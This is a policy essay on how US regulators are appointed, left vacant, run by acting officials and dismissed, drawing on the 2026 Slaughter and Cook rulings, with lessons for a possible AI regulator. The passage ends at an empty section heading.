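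In 2021, Biden nominated Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, to be comptroller of the currency, the official who supervises national banks. Omarova had proposed that the Federal Reserve take over ordinary bank deposits, and had said that many small fossil-fuel companies would probably go bankrupt and that this would help with climate change. Bankers' associations and every Republican on the banking committee objected, and some of the Republicans also raised Omarova's childhood in the Soviet Union. Several moderate Democrats reportedly told the White House they would vote no, and Omarova withdrew in December 2021. An acting comptroller ran the office for the rest of Biden's term, so the failed nomination hurt Biden less than the model assumes.

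Trump nominated Brian Quintenz in 2025 to chair the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and some cryptocurrency trading, but the nomination never reached a vote in committee. Quintenz had been a CFTC commissioner and then head of policy at the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, so Democrats worried about his ties to the industry. But the effective opposition came from within the industry. Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, who own the crypto exchange Gemini and had donated to Trump, questioned whether Quintenz was the right choice, and in July the White House asked the committee to delay its vote.

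In September Quintenz, the nominee for CFTC chair, published messages in which Tyler Winklevoss complained about the agency's past case against Gemini. Quintenz claimed that the Winklevoss twins had asked Trump to pause his nomination after failing to get the promises they wanted from him. The White House withdrew the nomination soon afterwards. If Quintenz's account is right, Gemini helped to choose the chair of an agency that regulates it without persuading any senators. The Senate confirmed the replacement, Michael Selig, in December as part of a group of nominees.

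The last case is Robert Califf, whom the Senate confirmed as head of the FDA by 89 votes to 4 in 2016 and by 50 to 46 in 2022. In 2022, Manchin and four others on the Democratic side opposed him, mostly over the agency's record on opioid painkillers and his income from drug companies. Most Republicans also voted no, after anti-abortion groups had lobbied them over the FDA's looser rules on abortion pills. Califf won because six Republicans voted for him. A model with a single scale of strictness fits this vote poorly, because his opponents wanted different things.

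Four of the six, Binz, Glick, Baran and Omarova, failed after critics in the Senate complained that they were too hard on an industry. Califf, whom critics called too close to an industry, was confirmed twice. This is a small sample of unusually bitter cases, and in three of the four failures Biden's party held no more than 51 seats, which gave a few senators from conservative states great power. But the risk is plausible because, as Stigler argued, companies have more reason to organise than voters do.

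### Do appointees manage worse than career officials?

Confirmation might still be worth the delay if it produced capable leaders. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) tested part of this by matching 614 federal programs to the 245 officials who ran the bureaus in charge of them. George W. Bush's White House budget office had graded the programs from 0 to 100 on their design, planning, management and results. Programs under career managers averaged about 70, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees about 64.

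Some of that gap might arise because appointees run larger or more difficult programs. But when Lewis compared programs of similar type and size and accounted for the politics at the time Congress created them, appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. He estimates that this is like moving from the 10th percentile to the 5th. Appointees were far less likely to have worked in the bureau before (25 percent of Senate-confirmed appointees, against 71 percent of career managers), and they stayed 20 months on average instead of 38. Lack of bureau experience and shorter tenure were both associated with lower scores.

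Appointees had more experience managing in companies and non-profits, but this was not linked to the scores. This weakens the case for choosing the head of an AI regulator mainly for a career in business. It is weaker evidence about the value of technical knowledge, which Lewis did not measure.

Senate confirmation does not seem to have helped. In the same comparison, appointees who needed no Senate vote scored about 3 points below career managers, a gap that could be due to chance, while Senate-confirmed appointees scored about 6 points below. The sample had fewer than 30 appointees who needed no vote, so this is weak evidence that confirmation makes things worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement. A better test would compare the same posts with and without confirmation. Congress removed the requirement from more than 160 posts in 2012, but the University of Chicago's Center for Effective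 Government lists the effect on appointees' qualifications and ideology as an open question.

*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) found that programs run by people who had worked for the president's campaign or party scored 9.1 to 13.5 points below those run by other appointees. The study had information on the managers of 977 of the 1,016 graded programs. But only 16 of those managers were former campaign or party workers, so a few bad ones could account for much of the gap. When Gallo and Lewis compared programs only within the same department, the gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

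The grades may be unreliable. The White House produced them, and programs in conservative agencies such as the Defense Department scored 4 to 8 points higher than those in liberal ones such as the Labor Department, which may reflect either quality or bias. Fewer than half of the career executives who took part in the grading thought it picked up real differences even sometimes. When Gallo and Lewis repeated the analysis using only the agencies whose executives trusted the grades more, both the gap between appointees and career managers and the larger gap for campaign workers remained.

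In the later study, the advantage of officials with fixed terms fell to about 5 points across all programs and to roughly zero in the agencies with trusted grades. Lewis had found that these officials scored 11 to 12 points higher, twice the appointee gap, which suggested that protecting officials from the president improves management.

Only about 7 percent of the programs in either study were regulatory, and a well-managed agency may still be unwilling to confront a company. The Center for Effective Government summarises the wider research as finding that appointee-run programs do worse on many measures. But voters would have little influence over a regulator run entirely by career officials, so the studies better support having fewer appointees, chosen for experience of the agency's work, than having none.

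### When the staff and the president disagree

The president can replace the appointees at the top of an agency, but most of the staff remain. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. It found that the share of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, while the share among civil servants hardly changed.

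They then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, the civil servants who award and supervise government contracts. They compared each officer's contracts in years when the officer's party held the White House with those in years when it did not, so that differences between officers, such as how careful they are, would not affect the result. In the mismatched years, cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value, which made the average overrun about 6 percent larger. (The estimate in the 2021 working paper was 8 percent.) The effect was concentrated in large, complicated contracts, which also ran late more often.

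Procurement officers did not get more or harder contracts when the other party was in power, so workload does not explain the result. Surveys of federal employees suggest that lower morale does, since people reported less effort and less identification with their agency's mission when they disagreed with the White House. The effect is modest, and buying services differs from testing a drug or an AI model. But the officers' motivation mattered most in complicated work that outsiders find hard to check, and testing a frontier model is that kind of work.

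Krause and Lewis (2024), in *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, instead studied whole agencies, 139 of them between 2002 and 2022. Agencies whose traditional mission clashed with the president's goals performed slightly worse on average than those in sympathy with the president, but the difference over a whole term could have been chance. There was no clear gap in the first year, but the clashing agencies had fallen behind by the fourth. The gaps in years two to four added up to roughly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary.

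Krause and Lewis suggest that the effect takes time because presidents need to get their own people, budgets and laws in place. Their example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose performance score peaked in Obama's last year and held up through Trump's first. The score fell in Trump's second year, after he had put the bureau temporarily under Mick Mulvaney without a Senate vote. Mulvaney had called for abolishing the bureau when he was in Congress.

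## What happens when a post is vacant or filled by a stand-in?

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets an acting official do the work of a vacant Senate-confirmed post for a limited time. President Trump used it to put Mick Mulvaney in charge of the consumer bureau without a Senate vote. The law keeps agencies running while nominees wait for the Senate, but a president can also use it to install someone the Senate might reject.

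A post counts as vacant when it has no confirmed holder, even if an acting official is doing the work. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, cite an estimate that, on average, a quarter of the most important posts were vacant between 1977 and 2005, and say the problem has grown since.

### Who may act, and for how long

By default the "first assistant" to the post, usually the deputy, takes over. The president can instead choose a senior employee of the same agency, or anyone the Senate has confirmed for another post, even in a very different field. Bill Pulte, who heads the housing finance regulator, was acting director of national intelligence from June to August 2026, according to *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026). Mulvaney qualified because the Senate had confirmed him as White House budget director. The consumer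 bureau's departing head had just promoted someone to deputy, and she claimed the job under the bureau's own law. A federal judge declined to block Mulvaney.

An acting official can normally serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post falls vacant around the time a new president takes office. The limit does not apply while a nomination is before the Senate. If the nomination fails, another 210 days begin, and again if a second one fails. Mulvaney's time would have run out in late June 2018, but Trump nominated a permanent director a few days earlier, and Mulvaney stayed until the Senate confirmed her that December.

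The Act normally bars a nominee for a post from filling it in an acting capacity. Otherwise a president could have nominees start work before the Senate had voted on them. Some first assistants are exempt, such as those the Senate has already confirmed as deputies.

When an acting official's time runs out, the work can usually continue without the title "acting". The Act protects only the duties that a law or regulation assigns to the vacant post alone, which are often few. The department can delegate the rest to any official for as long as it likes. Courts can cancel some decisions by people who had no right to act, but only on the protected duties, so Piper and Lewis are not quite right that nothing in the Act enforces the time limits.

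None of these limits applies to the director of CAISSI, since that post does not need the Senate's consent. Arvind Raman could remain its acting head indefinitely.

### Why a president might prefer an acting official

In the bargaining model of confirmation, a president must choose a nominee the pivotal senator will accept. Kinane (2021) argues in *Control without Confirmation* that presidents can also appoint someone temporarily or leave the post empty. The Senate cannot vote until the president submits a nominee. The best choice depends on the president's priorities and on what the post can do. An empty office may suit a president who wants the agency to do less, but expanding the agency's work requires someone in the post.

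Kinane tested this with data on vacancies in 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2016. Presidents were more likely to use temporary appointees in posts with a lot of power over policies they wanted to expand. This fits the argument, but senators may also resist nominees most for the posts that matter most to a president. Some acting officials may therefore be there because a nominee stalled in the Senate rather than because the president preferred a stand-in. The data also leave out the independent commissions.

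President Trump said in 2019 that he liked acting officials because they gave him more flexibility. In his first term he also wanted to abolish the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents, and declined to nominate members to it.

An acting official is usually less independent of politicians than a confirmed one. The president can replace an acting head without finding a successor the Senate will accept. Piper and Lewis point out that acting heads who are political appointees depend on the administration and its party for their next job. Career officials who serve as acting heads usually go back to being deputies, so they have reason to avoid controversy and stay on good terms with the next head. A regulator led by either kind of acting head may hesitate to start a long case against a powerful company.

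### Do vacancies make agencies perform worse?

Piper and Lewis used a 2020 survey that asked senior federal executives to rate from 1 to 5 how well their own agency carried out its mission. They averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies with Senate-confirmed heads, and counted the months each agency had gone without a confirmed head since Trump took office in January 2017. On average, the agencies had gone without one for 17 of the 42 months.

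Ratings were 0.07 to 0.13 points lower for each year of vacancy. For an agency with no confirmed head in the whole period, the estimated gap was 0.25 to 0.46 points. Piper and Lewis describe this as about one standard deviation (0.49), which fits the top of the range, but the bottom is only about half that. The smaller estimate comes from a simple comparison that does not adjust for differences between agencies, and it could be due to chance. The larger ones adjust for factors such as the type of agency and how often its head changed. Frequent changes of leader made no clear difference by themselves.

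Executives in agencies with long vacancies also reported lower satisfaction and less investment in the future. They said political appointees and congressional committees made less effort to get the agency what it needed. There was no clear difference in their sense of urgency.

*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, by Richardson, Piper and Lewis, gives an example of how a vacancy might hold back long-term projects. The Office of Personnel Management processes federal employees' retirement claims by hand and has long had a backlog. When Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, became acting director in January 2021, she knew she would serve only until the Senate confirmed someone. Automating the process would have taken years and needed the help of hundreds of agencies. Staff had little reason to start on a plan that the next director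 might drop, and Congress had little reason to fund it.

Because executives may rate their own agency too favorably, Richardson and colleagues also analyzed ratings of other agencies. In the same survey, executives had rated the three agencies they worked with most and two others. The study combined 4,555 of these ratings into scores for 142 agencies. Each year of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, and a vacancy lasting the whole period with a score about 0.50 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. Republican and Democratic executives broadly agreed on which agencies did well, and the link between vacancies and lower scores held when the study left out the nine agencies on which they clearly differed.

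Most of the damage seems to come early in a vacancy. In the second study, each extra month did less harm than the last, and after roughly three years further months made no difference. Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff and outsiders eventually start treating an acting head as permanent. The first study found no sign of this pattern, so the pattern is less certain than the overall link.

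The two studies agree partly because they share a survey, a period and two authors. Only 9 percent of the executives invited completed the survey, and it covered one administration at one point early in the pandemic. Poor performance may also cause vacancies, if troubled agencies find it harder to attract nominees. Piper and Lewis tested for this using 2014 staff ratings of agencies, which did not clearly predict later vacancies. But they also calculate that their result would no longer be statistically significant if an unmeasured factor explained only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in both vacancies and ratings.

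Surveys like this are even weaker evidence about independence, because an executive's rating of an agency's effectiveness doesn't show whether the agency gave in to the White House or went easy on a company. Fewer than one in five of the agencies in the first study were independent commissions, so the results may apply less strongly to regulators than to other offices.

### The case for acting officials

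Acting officials vary a great deal. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, argues in her 2020 article *Actings* that temporary leaders can bring expertise and stability to an agency. Career officials who become acting heads usually know the agency well, as McGettigan did, and Richardson and colleagues, citing O'Connell, say that promoting them may raise morale. Lewis's earlier finding that programs run by career managers scored higher than those run by appointees supports this view. An acting head promoted from within an AI testing centre would at least know how the tests work.

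This argument does not apply to acting officials who come from elsewhere in politics. Richardson and colleagues report that presidents increasingly choose political appointees for acting roles, and that these appointees often have fewer qualifications than career staff. Someone like Mulvaney or Pulte may have held high office without working in the field.

Piper and Lewis accept that a confirmed head may be no better than a permanent career official in the same job. Their evidence shows only that a confirmed head is better than a vacancy. I think agencies most likely suffer much more from having a temporary leader than from the lack of a Senate vote.

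 This would also explain why the damage fades once people expect an acting head to stay.

### When a commission loses its quorum

The Vacancies Act does not cover most commissions, so a president cannot put an acting member in an empty seat at an agency such as the FTC. If too many seats are empty, the commission loses its quorum and usually cannot issue rules, bring cases or decide appeals until the Senate confirms someone.

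Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, collected the rules of 76 commissions. Fifteen, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Election Commission, had no quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. The immediate cause was the removal of members in eight cases and a resignation in three. Three of the 15 already lacked a quorum before Trump returned to office.

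The effects of vacancies can last for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. A federal appeals court still refused to let civil servants skip the board, calling the problem a "temporary circumstance".

Commissions have found ways to keep working. Staff can generally still use powers that the members delegated to them before the quorum lapsed. Congress has set a quorum by law for only 41 of the 76 commissions, and courts have mostly let the others set their own. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, if fewer than three members are in office, those who remain are a quorum. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has the same rule, which in theory let it operate after four of its five members resigned in 2025.

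A commission has less freedom to operate with vacancies when Congress has set its quorum. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members for a quorum, but for more than two years two members decided cases alone, using powers the board had delegated before its membership fell below three. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no authority to do so.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. Because the commission had lost its quorum before, Congress lets two members act for six months if only two remain. Trump removed three members in May 2025, reducing the commission to two. One of them, Douglas Dziak, left that August, and Peter Feldman became the only member. The law does not provide for a quorum of one, so his decisions can be challenged in court.

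A commission with one member loses the main advantages of being a commission. That member has no colleagues to persuade, nobody from the other party can publish a dissent, and a partisan-balance rule has no effect. Since the Slaughter ruling, the president can also dismiss that member at will at most regulators.

The same could happen to the five-member digital regulator that MacCarthy proposes. A president who disliked it could deprive it of a quorum by dismissing three members or by not nominating replacements as terms expired. Bednar and Phillips argue that doing so may breach the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

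A regulator that stops working can hurt the companies it regulates. In 2017 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lacked a quorum for six months and could not approve new gas pipelines, so the industry wanted the seats filled. AI companies mostly don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so they would have less reason to complain if an AI commission lost its quorum.

### Jay Clayton's three jobs

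As of late November 2026, Jay Clayton, a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, held three posts that affect AI. The Senate had confirmed him for only one of them, director of national intelligence, on July 28 (Scripps News, *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence*, 2026).

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that coordinates the government's engagement with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026)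 describes a broad role that also covers domestic technology and economic policy. The role does not need the Senate's consent, and senators could hardly have questioned Clayton about it in July, more than two months before Trump announced it.

Clayton became acting national cyber director on November 23. The post requires Senate confirmation, but the Vacancies Act let him fill it because the Senate had confirmed him as intelligence director. Four days earlier, Trump had named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. He then decided to nominate her for the permanent job, and she had to give up the acting one. She is working as a senior adviser in the office while she waits.

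Trump does not seem to have been trying to avoid the Senate, since he replaced an acting official with a nominee. A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi (2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*) that strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump. He also had reason to hurry, because Democrats will control the Senate from January.

But the Act would allow a long wait. If Trump sends the nomination in January 2027 and the Senate never votes on it, Clayton could act until the Senate returned it, probably around the start of 2028, and for 210 days after that. If Trump made a second nomination during those days, Clayton could stay until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

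There are practical arguments for combining the jobs. The same White House official said that Clayton already worked closely with the cyber director's office and the National Security Agency (NSA) through his AI role. One person who knows all three offices may settle disputes faster than three people who do not. But each job is demanding, and Clayton spent the Sunday before his latest appointment explaining recent technology outages on three television programmes.

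Holding both roles also weakens a check on AI policy. Under Trump's June order, the NSA, one of the intelligence agencies Clayton oversees, helps measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton also coordinates the policy that relies on those measurements. If the results were awkward for the White House, he would be responsible for both the evidence and the policy it undermined.

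CAISSI may be affected too. Under the plan reported in October, three of its senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios and to the national cyber director, so for now they could be reporting to Clayton as well as Kratsios. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which also has a part in the cyber measurements, has no confirmed director either. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, but Starks reports that several senators have placed holds that could delay a vote until 2027.

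## Can a president dismiss a regulator who disagrees?

A US president can now dismiss almost any regulator for disagreeing, including those the Senate has confirmed. Until June 29, 2026, for-cause protections barred presidents from doing this to members of 17 federal boards and commissions. The Supreme Court then ruled that Congress may not protect FTC members this way, and its reasoning probably covers nearly every other regulator.

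### From a postmaster to a trade commissioner

The Constitution specifies how senior officials are appointed but, apart from impeachment, not how they can be removed. The First Congress debated this for days in 1789 while setting up a department of foreign affairs, and concluded that the president could dismiss the department's head without asking the Senate. Lawyers still disagree about whether that decision also meant that Congress could never limit the president's reasons for dismissing an official.

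President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court held that the law was invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone and so must be free to remove people "for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

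Nine years later the Court ruled that a president could not fire members of the FTC at will. The 1914 law that created the commission let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin D. Roosevelt alleged none of these when he fired William Humphrey, a conservative who disliked the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for his lost pay. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They held that the FTC helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and helped the courts by judging cases. Since it used none of the president's own power, they reasoned, the Myers rule did not apply.

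Humphrey, whom the best-known case for regulators' independence from politicians protected, was an odd example of a neutral expert, and it is doubtful that he was independent of industry. In an opinion attached to the 2026 ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a failed Senate candidate who seems to have got the job through party loyalty and perhaps through close connections with lumber companies in the north-west, which an FTC investigation had recently embarrassed.

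Congress later created dozens of commissions on the FTC model. From 2010 the Court refused to extend the 1935 decision to new kinds of agency, and in 2020 it struck down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau director's protection from dismissal. Commissions with several members kept that protection.

### The case of Rebecca Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any fault, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The commission then had two Republicans, and a third was awaiting a Senate vote. That confirmation would have given Republicans a majority even without the dismissals. The dismissals left the commission with no dissenting members.

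Slaughter sued. A district judge ordered her reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because Humphrey's Executor, a precedent about the same agency, was binding. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025, which kept her out of office while it considered the case. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court overruled what remained of Humphrey's Executor by six votes to three.

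Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's argument on accountability. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot use it without help, so officials who enforce the law use the president's power, not their own. If the president cannot dismiss them, they can use that power against the president's wishes, and voters who dislike the result cannot tell who is at fault. Roberts wrote that when the president can dismiss them, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire".

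Roberts also argued that shielding independent commissions from the president does not free them from politics, and often makes them more obedient to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article in support, written by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. He added that if Congress could protect FTC commissioners whenever that seemed reasonable, it could do the same for officials at the EPA or in most of the Justice Department.

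After that, the FTC was an easy case for the majority. The commission administers about 80 laws, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that accountability matters but argued that continuity and impartiality are constitutional values too, and that a president who can fire anyone weakens both. She quoted Senator Daniel Webster, who warned in 1835 that an unlimited power of dismissal would breed "pliant subserviancy" in place of public spirit.

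She added that presidents already had plenty of control over the FTC. They could choose its chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job, and its priorities had shifted with each president from Bush to Biden. In her view, Congress and the president should decide how much more control is wise, and since 1887 they had agreed to create commissions whose members could not be dismissed at will.

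The majority's argument is much stronger for broad policy than for single technical decisions. Voters choose presidents partly for their attitude to business, and a commission that blocked a newly elected president for years would frustrate those voters. But hardly any voter will find out that a commissioner was dismissed for refusing to call a particular product safe, and those who do will have many other reasons to vote for or against the president. Voters can hold a president accountable only if they can see what happened, and an official whom the president can dismiss at will has less reason to tell them.

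Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power it gives the president. Congress let the commissions write rules and judge disputes, quite possibly because it thought they would be independent, and the president now controls all of these powers. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an inquiry by one agency, only to face a hostile new rule from another. A president can veto any bill that takes these powers back, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. An AI regulator could pose the same danger. The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in 2026 but had no AI regulator to use against it.

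### What the Court left open

Formally, the ruling covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is slightly more cautious than MacCarthy about how much further it reaches, and says similar provisions at dozens of agencies "appear to be on precarious legal footing". The majority did not define executive power, but it named three clear examples:

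- making binding rules for private parties;
- judging cases inside the agency;
- suing on behalf of the United States.

Congress might still be able to protect the leaders of an agency with none of these powers from dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and quoted an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An office that tested AI models and reported its findings to Congress might qualify, though no court has ruled on one. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would be unlikely to qualify, because it is part of an executive department and no law protects its director.

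The majority also left aside specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except the part that set out these reservations.

For a technical regulator, the most important open question is whether officials below the top can be protected from dismissal. Lawyers call some of these officials "inferior officers", meaning they have limited authority and answer to someone other than the president. Court decisions going back to 1886 allow Congress to protect some of them from dismissal. But the majority described a chain of dependence running from the president down to the lowest officers, and Sotomayor pointed out that this reasoning could extend to inferior officers and perhaps civil servants. The government's lawyer did not deny this at the hearing.

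The administration has acted without waiting for an answer. Gorsuch mentions a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands more jobs into a category of policy posts that lack the usual civil-service protection against dismissal. The head of a model-testing team could fall into that category, depending on how the administration describes the job.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook keep her job as a governor of the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the head of the housing finance regulator, published a post accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she became a governor. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced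 her dismissal five days later.

Roberts also wrote the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), this time joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from the FTC case. He held that Trump should first have explained the evidence to Cook and given her a chance to reply by a deadline. The justices ruled that Congress may protect the governors, but did not decide whether the accusation is true or would justify dismissal. Trump may try again with a proper procedure.

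Their reason was mostly historical. The First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered to private shareholders and not to the president, as did most directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Alexander Hamilton had argued that governments are tempted by short-term gains, so even the suspicion of political meddling would destroy confidence in such a bank. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve follows in this tradition.

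Nobody had argued the point thoroughly, because the government did not dispute it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The report calls Cook the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for similar models from the founding era when other officials claim protection. An AI regulator will struggle to find one. Congress probably could not get round this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because Roberts, in a footnote, declined to suggest that the Fed could take on new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

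But part of the reasoning in Cook applies far beyond banking. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and the knowledge would weigh on her "as [s]he decided what to say and how to vote". The same would be true of someone voting on whether a reactor or an AI model is safe. The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history, and never claimed that other regulators are better able to resist this pressure. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should benefit from this treatment.

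### Partisan-balance rules without dissenters

The FTC ruling left partisan-balance rules in place, so the law still allows no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party. But it does not oblige the president to fill the other seats. The rule worked because members of the other party could stay until their terms ended, whether or not the president liked them. A president who can dismiss them can obey the rule and still have a commission made up of only one party. On the day of the ruling, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

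In the first half of 2026, before the Court ruled, the Partnership for Public Service counted 20 members with for-cause protection whom Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss, on 12 of the 17 bodies with that protection. It also counted 16 Democrats whom he had dismissed or tried to dismiss from 11 bodies with partisan-balance rules. The two counts may overlap. Nine of the 23 bodies with partisan-balance rules had no member from the opposition. The Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans to these bodies since Trump's return and no Democrats.

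Most of these dismissals happened while Humphrey's Executor was still the law. Members of at least eight agencies sued, but several dropped their cases before the end. Because its protection took more than a year to enforce, it was not much use to officials who needed a salary in the meantime.

A dissenting member rarely wins a vote but sees the staff's evidence, can publish objections and can tell Congress what the majority ignored. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has only one member left, so no one there can do this. Under that member, the commission has changed how it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules, and the Partnership says the new method puts a lower value on the loss of children's lives. There may be good reasons for the change, but without a dissenting member the public is less likely to hear the case against it from someone who has seen the evidence.

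### Did the protection work while it lasted?

Congress hoped that long terms and protection from dismissal would let experts decide without political pressure. In *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008), Neal Devins and David Lewis argued that party polarisation had undermined this plan. Presidents had more reason to choose loyal partisans for the seats they controlled, and members from the other party had more reason to resist the president. A new president might face a hostile majority at first, but the commission could be expected to go along with the White House once the president's appointees held most of the seats.

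The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission both changed direction with each new president. The law never explicitly protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal without cause, but Gorsuch notes that the agency was generally independent in practice anyway. Custom seems to have provided some of the independence that lawyers credited to the statutes, and a president can break a custom more easily than a law.

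In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel used records of political donations to estimate appointees' political views. They found that partisan-balance rules made a difference, although sceptics had suspected that presidents evaded them by filling the other party's seats with its most agreeable members, such as conservative Democrats under a Republican president. Members from the other party had become more reliably opposed to the president's views as the parties drew apart and liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became hard to find.

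Donations are a crude guide to how someone will vote on a merger or a safety standard, and real opponents on a commission can still lose every vote. But together the two studies indicate that polarisation made majorities more loyal to the president and dissenters more sincere. Before 2025, the law mostly slowed a new president's takeover of an agency and kept informed critics inside it. That is much less than neutral expertise, but critics who can see the evidence are valuable at an agency whose work outsiders cannot easily check.

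### The dismissal of a nuclear commissioner

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and its members had the same for-cause protection as the FTC's. Trump appointed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to the commission in 2020. Joe Biden made him chair and later gave him a second term, due to last until 2029. On June 13, 2025 the White House dismissed Hanson in a short email that gave no cause. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction.

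Three weeks before dismissing Hanson, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Hanson was not an obvious obstacle to this. While he was chair, the commission approved construction of a test reactor by Kairos Power, the first American reactor in decades not to use water as its coolant. But his dismissal ended a three-to-two Democratic majority. At a Senate hearing that September, one of the two remaining Democrats, Bradley Crowell, said he could lose his own job any day.

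There is no good evidence that, since Hanson's dismissal, the NRC has licensed a reactor he would have refused, and the staff still do the engineering reviews. An effect on the remaining commissioners is more plausible. If the White House had dismissed him over a particular vote, they would know what kind of vote could get them dismissed. Because it gave no reason, they have to guess, and a cautious commissioner might avoid disagreeing at all. A safety regulator needs members who will insist on another test even when the president and the industry both want an answer.

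The industry does not always welcome this kind of pressure. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, warned that dismissing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Companies that invest for 60 years want a licence that the next president will respect. AI companies replace their models within months, so they have less reason to care whether an approval will outlast a president.

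### A new AI commission

If Congress creates the five-member commission that MacCarthy wants and lets it make rules, fine companies or take them to court, it can no longer rely on for-cause protection for the commission's members, because the Court calls these powers executive. Congress could write the protection into the law anyway, but courts that find such a clause invalid have usually deleted it and left the rest of the law in force. The president would then control an agency whose powers Congress had chosen on the assumption that it would be independent of the president.

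Roberts wrote that senators may reject a president's preferred candidates, but that a president need not keep officials he cannot work with. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require the Senate's consent for lower posts. In an AI commission, that might include the head of model testing, though the appointment would then take longer.

Senators can reject a bad replacement, which leaves the seat empty, but they cannot keep a good commissioner in office. They have the most influence before the first members take office, when a president who wants the agency to act needs their votes. Later, their best protection is the president's fear of a difficult confirmation fight, and Trump's dismissals suggest that this fear is not enough on its own. Rules on how a commission votes might provide some of the independence that legal protection used to provide.

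The ruling may also change who applies. An engineer who gives up company shares to serve a seven-year term could now lose the post in the first month. Candidates who expect to agree with the president face less risk, as do those whose old employer would gladly take them back. The second group has a reason not to offend that employer.

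## Do financial regulators go easy on future employers?

Financial regulators who later take industry jobs do not seem to be softer in general than colleagues who stay, and several studies find them tougher. But researchers have found that some credit-rating analysts favoured the particular firm that later hired them. They have found the same among patent examiners, who work outside finance but are easier to study. Nearly all of this research is about the United States.

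### Three ways a future job could change decisions

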